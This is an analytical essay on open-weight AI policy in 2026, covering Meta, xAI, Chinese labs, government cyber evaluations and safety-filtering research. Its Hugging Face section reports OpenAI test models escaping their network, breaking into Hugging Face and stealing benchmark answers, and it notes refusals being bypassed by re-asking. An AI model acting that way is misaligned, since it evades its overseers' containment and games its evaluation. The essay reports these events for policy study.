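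He divided the safety risks into accidents and deliberate misuse. He argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because many people can examine them. As for misuse, he argued that if everyone has roughly the same models, governments and large companies can keep small groups of attackers in check because they have the computing power to run far more copies. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, since a spy could carry the weights out on a thumb drive.

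Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them would be irresponsible.

### The 2025 letter and the closed Muse Spark

His next major statement, a short letter of 30 July 2025, was about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that is more capable than people and works for each individual. Madhyamam's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI ‘personal superintelligence’* quotes him as favouring "putting this power in people's hands". But he also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He did not say which abilities would be too dangerous to publish, so if Meta later closed a model, outsiders could not check whether safety was the reason.

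Meta had other reasons to reconsider by then. Business Standard reports that Llama 4's poor reception in 2025 forced a change of strategy, and that Meta set up an expensive new team to catch up. Meta released the team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, but reports that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family.

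Danger was probably not Meta's main reason for closing Muse Spark. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model led on some health tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, the skills that would matter most to someone planning a cyberattack. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume releasing some open models now that its new laboratory was "up and running". That makes the closed period sound like a pause while a new team got organised.

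Meta also began selling access to an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories' prices as having "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can use advertising revenue to subsidise its models. It can therefore undercut companies that depend on API income. Now that Meta sells model access, Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that it had no model business to protect is weaker.

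### Washington considers restricting Chinese models

In June 2026 a panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

The launch of Kimi K3 in mid-July revived the idea. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official also claimed Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed. Moonshot denied distilling American models. It attributed K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture, according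 to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

GZERO Media reported that the White House was considering adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which mainly restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms. Listing a laboratory would not by itself stop anyone from downloading weights that are already public, but many businesses would probably stop using its models to be safe. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

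*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had taken no such step by mid-October, and no general ban appears to have followed by early December. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but for a different reason. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that officials feared the unit could divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denied ever having done so.

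Congress focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. Zhou describes a House bill from October that would stop federal agencies from using them or buying software built on them. An American company could still sell a product that runs on Qwen to a bank. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using ten named Chinese developers' models or any model substantially derived from them. Officials would struggle to apply the rule on derived models, because Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives.

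In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged similar bans for all federal systems and for sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Congress had not released the final defence bill when Eastland reported on it in early December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

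The charge against Moonshot remains publicly unresolved. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot, and their claims do not show how much of K3's ability came from American models.

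The delay of Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is some of the better evidence that distillation matters. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective defences against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Zhipu had been relying to some degree on other companies' outputs. Anthropic says its new defences cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract. Zhou reports that David Sacks saw such measures as reducing the need for the government to step in.

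US limits on access to chips may slow Chinese open models more than either dispute. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates between major models, while losing overseas computing power would hurt the large initial training runs. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

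### The industry's letter

On 24 July 2026, while officials were debating a response to K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lichtenberg counted roughly 25 signatories that day. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*, and Microsoft later closed the list at more than 270. Anthropic never signed, and Dario Amodei published his own position on 27 July.

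The signatories do not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. They begin with access, arguing that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training one from scratch or paying top prices for every task. American companies already do this, often with Chinese models. The House investigation found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families. It also concluded that American open models did not match the Chinese ones on price and performance. In July 2026 the access argument was therefore largely an argument against restricting Chinese models, even though the signatories presented it as a way for America to lead.

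They also argue that open weights increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application companies. This effect is clearer for hosting than for training. Few companies can afford to build K3's successor, and cheap hosting does not help them pay for it. Open weights will probably lower the price of existing models more reliably than they increase the number of companies making new ones.

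The argument about customer control doesn't depend on a forecast, because a company can decide for itself whether independence is worth the cost of the hardware and engineers it needs to run its own copy of a model.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that open-source software has shown that public scrutiny can make a system safer than secrecy does.

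The comparison with software works for some dangers, because people who run software usually want its faults fixed. If a model gives wrong medical advice or leaks private data, outside researchers can find the problem, and the hospitals using the model will want the corrected version. The comparison works badly for misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack sees a missing safeguard as an advantage and will keep the old copy.

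The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with theft. Willison found this the one surprising part of the letter. The signatories are right about the technique, since a company that trains a small model on the outputs of its own large one is also distilling. The dispute with Moonshot is about whose outputs a developer may use and how it may obtain them. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". That wording leaves open whether breaking a company's terms of service is enough to make distillation unlawful.

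Finally, they ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, avoid "premature restrictions", and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but released weights can't be recalled, and the first demonstration may come from a model that thousands of people already have.

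### Jensen Huang

Huang shared the letter in his first post on X. He wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", and that open ones strengthen security, speed up innovation and let users remain independent. His call for frontier open models goes further than the policies of OpenAI and Google, which publish open models weaker than their best closed ones.

Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia argues that defenders lose time when they cannot inspect, adapt and run a model themselves, and cites the Hugging Face break-in that month as an example. It accepts that attackers can weaken an open model's safeguards, but says misuse is not unique to open systems. That is true, but it does not address Amodei's argument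 about monitoring and recall.

Huang has also praised Chinese open models as "excellent" and once predicted that China would win the AI race. Nvidia gains when any developer's model creates demand for its chips, so his view fits its business. Zhou reports that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in an American alternative, the start-up Reflection AI, which released its first open model, Beam, in October.

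His standing in Washington suffered in November. He lost his job for 11 days after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under US investigation for possibly smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls on 3 December. These events may make politicians less willing to listen to his arguments about open weights, though they don't affect the arguments themselves.

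### Elon Musk and Grok

Elon Musk made the argument about concentrated power long before Zuckerberg did. In December 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI, he told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it alone. He was less firm in private. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that he replied "Yup" in January 2016 when Ilya Sutskever told him the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI.

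Elon Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, partly for abandoning openness. Eleven days later, he promised that his company, xAI, would open-source its Grok model that week. xAI published Grok-1's weights on 17 March under a permissive licence.

Musk took longer to keep his next promise. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, he said that xAI would publish each model once its successor was fully out, and that it would release Grok 2 when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI released the weights in August, six months later and after it had launched Grok 4. The new licence barred people from using Grok 2 to train other models. Musk then said that Grok 3 would become open in about six months, which would have been around February 2026.

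Up to August 2025, xAI had kept both promises, though it kept the second late and with more restrictions. Publishing a model only after replacing it gives researchers something to study and users a free alternative. It does much less to prevent the concentration Musk warned about in 2015, because xAI keeps the weights of its strongest model private. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later signed the July letter, and its AI business, now called SpaceXAI, was a founding member of Nvidia's alliance.

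### Zuckerberg's return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* and the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a PC with one graphics card. The model has a permissive licence, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued mostly about developers, costs and Meta's freedom from Apple, but now he began with political power. He wrote that if a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off, and that no single system could be benevolent to everyone because people want incompatible things. He therefore wants many people to have AI that serves their own aims, so that they can check one another and the institutions above them. He considers it most dangerous for leading laboratories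 to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, and engineers to work with them, so that it can protect critical systems before the public gets access. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster and to control the physical materials needed for biological and chemical weapons, which he thinks are easier to control than knowledge. At Meta, independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This would give outsiders some influence, but the directors depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats, and he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled.

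He supports continued controls on chip exports to China but opposes restricting foreign open models. He wants American models to win by being better, and says they face more restrictions on training data than their foreign competitors. He also defends distillation more broadly than the July letter does, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Taken literally, that principle would permit much of what Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing. It would also help Meta, which has been trying to catch up with the companies whose models are most worth distilling.

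Zuckerberg says less about Meta's interest than he did in 2024. He presents Meta as the company that wants to empower individuals while most other laboratories serve institutions. *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (PPC Land) points out that advertising brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the computing power he describes. A personal agent that knows someone's goals, health and family would be very valuable to such a business, although he promises a private mode that Meta cannot read. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) contrasts the essay with a Meta model's hacking of another company only days earlier, which Zuckerberg does not mention.

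The same day, Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, and the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same model. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far.

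Meta kept its promise in about nine weeks, but it gave the open version extra safety training, so the published weights may differ from those behind its paid service. It also used a licence with "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing but some presumably must pay. Meta says the model met the thresholds in its own safety framework, but it released the weights before the full evaluation report. Business Standard cites two sources who said the Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

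### Does wide release balance power?

Zuckerberg supports his case with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the advantage would cancel out and courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. One person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to fix their systems.

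The lawyer example depends on the structure of a trial, where each side can answer the other and a judge decides before anyone suffers the consequences. An attacker can do harm before the victim has a chance to respond. In cybersecurity, both sides are at least looking for the same flaws, so a defender who finds one first can fix it. But a small water company may take months to install a fix that was available on the first day.

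Biology fits the example worst. Suppose a million people download a model that can help make a dangerous virus, and ten of them want to make one. The other 999,990 copies don't remove that danger. They may help researchers find a vaccine sooner, but Amodei points out that such defences take years. This is the main reply to Zuckerberg, and it holds even if most people mean well and the defenders are at least as capable as the attackers.

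He partly anticipates it. He writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against, and will have more computing power and sometimes better models. This is a reasonable hope for cybersecurity, but it changes his argument. Society would then be safe because governments and large companies stay ahead of individuals, which is a milder concentration of power than a monopoly. By planning to give the government early access to new models, he also accepts that some institutions should have a powerful model before everyone else.

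Unequal computing power is another problem for the idea that publishing weights spreads power. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two top-end Mac Studio computers, but someone with those Macs could run only a tiny fraction of the copies that Meta could, as the company planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Zuckerberg warns that a self-improving AI system might use its computers so efficiently that it outmatched everyone else combined, and he wants companies such as Meta to build enough data centres to prevent this. The public would then depend on those companies to use the data centres for the public's goals.

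Still, the danger he describes is real, and keeping weights private does nothing to reduce it. A developer with sole control of a very capable model can decide who may use it, and a government can take over that decision. Wide API access would spread many of the benefits but leave that power in place, whereas publishing the weights removes it. The case for publishing therefore depends on how much one distrusts whoever controls the API, compared with the people who would misuse a downloaded copy.

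There are also ways to limit concentrated power without publishing every model. Daly argues in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that an elite controlling superintelligence and Meta distributing it to everyone are not the only options. He suggests independent audits, liability for harm, rules for high-risk uses and public research funding. These would constrain a closed developer, but only if a government is able and willing to enforce them, and they offer little protection if the government itself abuses the technology.

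Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for models whose worst misuse would do limited damage, because the benefits of independence are large and society can recover from mistakes. It is weakest for biological weapons. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and he proposes to "adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear. Meta could then stop publishing new models, but it could not take back the models that had helped cause the harm.

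## Do released weights help attackers more than defenders?

Dario Amodei thinks wide access to powerful models could well help attackers more than defenders, while the signatories of the July 2026 industry letter think it strengthens defence. Chinese founders have seldom discussed the question, though Tang Jie has said that real security comes from wide participation. The question is largely factual, and government testers have begun to measure part of the answer for cyberattacks but have published much less about biology.

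### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds, which depends on what attackers can already get. Suppose criminals with ordinary tools break into 100 small companies a year, and a new model would let them break into 160. If nothing comparable is available, publishing the model's weights adds 60 break-ins a year. If the criminals can already download another model that lets them break into 155, publishing adds only 5.

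The benefits of releasing a model's weights should also be measured against what is already available. If defenders could already download a model nearly as good, the new one prevents few extra break-ins. A company that plays down the risk of a release because similar models exist should therefore play down the release's value to defenders too.

The comparison should include closed models only to the extent that attackers can actually use them. A closed model may be far more capable than any downloadable model, but its developer can filter requests and close accounts.

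### How well open models attack computer systems

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to ones that called for ten or more years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

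AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on their own, using a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

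On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

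The testers also asked K3 to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the best American models scored much higher. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, but the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

By these measures, K3 was somewhat more capable than the models anyone could already download, but an open release of the best American models would have added much more. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access and directs it to do so. Their test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out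 of the open models in its earlier test, whereas a determined attacker would.

The lag also understates how useful an open model is to criminals, because the joint test ran the American companies' models without the filters that protect their public versions. A criminal who signs up for a closed model gets the filtered version, while K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without stating a malicious purpose.

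Open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but the extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the hard steps.

CAISI's broader evaluations generally show Chinese models further behind American ones than they are in cyber. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across many subjects. GLM-5.2 matched a model six months older in overall ability, but in cyber it matched one only four months older. A policy based on general ability could therefore miss a model that is unusually good at hacking.

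AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and it warned that its results could not predict when an open model would make similar jumps.

### The Hugging Face break-in

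In the best-known case of an open model helping a defender, the attack came from closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program on OpenAI's own network, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026).

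According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers, then stole passwords and keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions.

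The team's requests were full of real attack commands, and closed models' filters blocked them, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With the model's help, the team worked out the order of events, found which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks instead concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks Chinese ones will do. This would loosen the filters on closed models without requiring anyone to publish weights. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that the episode was not an argument against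 safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

That advice is sound. A filter that can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker slows the investigator down when speed matters most, and an open model solves that problem. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders. If Hugging Face had already been a member, a closed model might have done the same analysis, but Hugging Face would have had to send stolen credentials to an outside provider during the break-in.

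The case is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. The letter's signatories say defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to the attackers', but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol and an even stronger unreleased model. Reading the logs evidently did not require a model as good at hacking as those two. Forlini also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face mentions it only for the later analysis. The company ended the intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, and does not credit GLM-5.2 with any of that work.

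Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. Its staff run large models as part of their work, while a hospital under attack might have neither the chips nor the people to do the same. One successful defense also doesn't show how many attacks open models make possible. CrowdStrike has reported hackers using a DeepSeek model in 14 countries, but comparing individual cases can't establish whether open models help attackers more than defenders. The break-in does show that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety, since the attacking models were OpenAI's own.

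### Patches and vaccines

The argument in Microsoft's letter that scrutiny improves security works best for flaws in ordinary software. Such flaws can be fixed quickly, and once someone has written a fix, others can copy it with almost no effort. Hugging Face announced the break-in within days of detecting it, and by then it had closed the flaws used to get in.

Defenders benefit most if they get a new model before attackers do. Suppose the model can find a serious flaw in a common program within a day, and most companies take two months to install a fix. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have about two months to use the flaw. If the program's maker gets the model four months earlier, most companies will have installed the fix before attackers can start looking. This is a reason to give defenders a closed model first and publish the weights later. That approach works less well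 for an organisation that writes its own software and has no access to the closed model.

Biology is different because a defence is a physical product. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei warned that defence against a weaponised virus would take years, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The first vaccines arrived within a year of the outbreak, but making and delivering enough for everybody took much longer. Even if a model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, someone would still have to test it on people, manufacture it and administer it.

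The signatories mention cyber attackers but not biological weapons, and their argument about scrutiny doesn't answer the concern about those weapons. If outside researchers discover that a published model gives dangerous help with biological viruses, they can warn people, but they can't fix a population's vulnerability to a virus the way they could patch a flaw in software.

Amodei is probably right that biological defence would be slower than attack, but that alone doesn't show that today's open models make an attack much more likely. The attacker would still need materials, skill and a laboratory, and the model would have to help with the parts that currently stop people. There is little public evidence on whether open models can do that. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check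 whether the answers were correct. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss used written questions, not laboratory work. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Since anyone can train away a published model's refusals, researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, they removed every document in the main training set that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats, which was about 8 per cent of the documents. In the last stage of training, one version also used a small classifier to put harmless documents back. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but did no better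 than guessing on questions about threat-related biology in the harder of two formats.

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid another safeguard tested for comparison.

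Filtering is a large improvement, but a filtered model could still answer questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool might look up what it never learned. A second safeguard helped against this, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied passages. They note that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model anyway. Their questions tested knowledge of facts related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. Each simulated attack on the model took only about 17 hours on two chips, whereas OpenAI's worst-case test assumed an attacker with several million dollars.

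The modular training that Amodei cites tries to make dangerous knowledge removable instead of leaving it out of training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small group of extra units to every layer of a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, the program updates the virology units and often freezes the general weights, so most of the new knowledge is stored in those units. Deleting the units afterwards removes that knowledge. A company could publish the weights without them and offer the full model only to vetted laboratories.

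In an 800-million-parameter model with separate units for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, deleting a unit worked nearly as well as never training the model on that subject. The deleted knowledge was also about as hard to restore by malicious training as it was in a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude it. By contrast, a method that tried to erase knowledge from a finished model only hid it, and a little further training brought it back.

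Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the method's relative advantage grew with size. But the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and the risk of someone building a weapon depends on absolute ability. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the study measured how well models predicted text, not what they could do, and some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with general knowledge to separate. Anthropic has not used the method in Claude and is not sure it ever will.

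Even if these methods work on large models, they suit biology better than cybersecurity. Few users of an open model need advanced virology, and those who do can apply for special access. In cybersecurity, though, finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skills as finding one to attack. A version of GLM-5.2 without any knowledge of attacks might have been useless to Hugging Face. Developers such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have cut back their models' cyber abilities, therefore risk making those models less useful to defenders as well.

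### Do governments test open models first?

Government evaluators sometimes test a model before its weights are released, but usually no rule requires it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and published its report three weeks after the release, too late to affect it. K3 was easier to test in time because Moonshot offered it as a service for more than a week before publishing the weights. AISI and CAISI tested it during that period, though the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a selection of their tests. Moonshot did not have to wait for the results.

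The United States had begun expanding its testing of closed models that spring. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release.

On 4 August officials told the companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The rules are not public, but sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that they cover only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. The Straits Times reported in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that the exemption extends to Chinese open models, and called it a setback for Amodei.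 The exemption may not be permanent, because officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that day that the government wanted to support American open models and that a "regulatory regime" would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. He was arguing against mandatory rules, but the programme was voluntary. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption more directly, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checks would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

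Open and closed models do need different tests. For an open model, testers should remove the refusals and train it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That justifies a separate test rather than an exemption, since testing before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall published weights. A better objection is that a voluntary American programme would mostly burden American developers while Chinese developers kept publishing. However, the K3 assessment shows that testers can sometimes examine a Chinese model in time without such a programme.

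### Results that should change minds

Amodei says testing should decide whether open models are riskier, so some results ought to reassure him. The most persuasive result would be that a large open model, filtered or built in modules, stayed below a danger threshold in biology even after a well-funded team had trained it to cause harm and given it search tools. In cybersecurity, he should soften his position if defenders using open models prevented more damage than attackers using the same models caused. Measuring that would require many months of records of both.

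The letter's signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms. In biology, evidence short of an actual attack should be enough to convince them. Researchers could give one group of novices a new open model with its refusals removed, a second group an older open model, and a third only the internet. All three groups would then attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. If the first group did far better than the other two, the new model would add serious risk, and its developer would have good reason to keep the weights private. In cybersecurity, the case for keeping weights private should be similar if a series of damaging break-ins depended on downloaded models and defenders with the same models could not stop them in time.

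## Do the stated reasons match what companies release?

Liang Wenfeng says he publishes DeepSeek's models for the sake of his team. Dario Amodei says nobody can take back published weights, and Mark Zuckerberg says he wants to spread power. A sceptic could give a simpler explanation, that companies behind the frontier publish models they couldn't sell for much, companies ahead keep theirs private because they can sell them for more, and the leaders find their reasons afterwards. The economics of open weights makes this plausible, and by late 2026 companies had made enough release decisions to test it.

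### Earning money from a model anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, any host with enough chips can sell access to the model. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the price then depends on the cost of renting chips, not on what a single seller chooses to charge.

A developer that releases its weights can still make money. It can try to run the model more cheaply than anyone else, as Liang says DeepSeek does. It can sell something the model's users need, as Alibaba does with server rental and Nvidia with chips, or offer a support contract that makes it liable when something goes wrong. It can charge large commercial users through its licence. It can also use its fame to raise money. Taboga cites a report that, days after Kimi K3's launch, Moonshot was planning to list in Hong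 Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue.

Prices for Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6 show how much other hosts can undercut a developer. In June 2026, Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compared the list prices of 22 hosts, including Moonshot. Eleven were cheaper than Moonshot, seven charged the same and three charged more. A customer who sent the model 150 million tokens a month and received 30 million back would have paid $263 at Moonshot or $204 at Io Net, which is 22 per cent less. If the customer switched to Io Net, Moonshot would lose the $263 but save the cost of serving the requests. Io Net can charge less partly because it did not pay to train the model and does not have to pay for the next one.

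A company has much more to lose by publishing its weights if its model is well ahead of the open ones. Suppose an open model can do a job for $1, and a better closed model saves the customer $20 of corrections. The closed model's developer can charge up to $21. If it published the weights, hosts would soon sell the same model for little more than the cost of the chips, and customers would keep most of the $20. A company whose model is no better than the open one can charge only about $1 anyway, so it gives up very little by publishing.

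Customers pay more for closed models. In a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, cited by Taboga, closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models, although the open models reached about 90 per cent of the closed models' performance. Customers pay some of that premium for reliability and to avoid rebuilding software around a new model.

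The premium doesn't guarantee that customers will stay. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research showing that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace change with their relative prices and abilities. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. Traffic to those closed models still nearly tripled over the same months, so open models gained share mostly by winning new business. But OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most.

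### What the licences reveal

A company's licence shows which uses of its model it wants to be paid for, or at least credited for. These are the main terms, roughly from the loosest to the strictest:

- **DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss** have standard permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0. Anyone may run, alter and resell the models.
- **Llama** is free for most businesses, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission. Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms".
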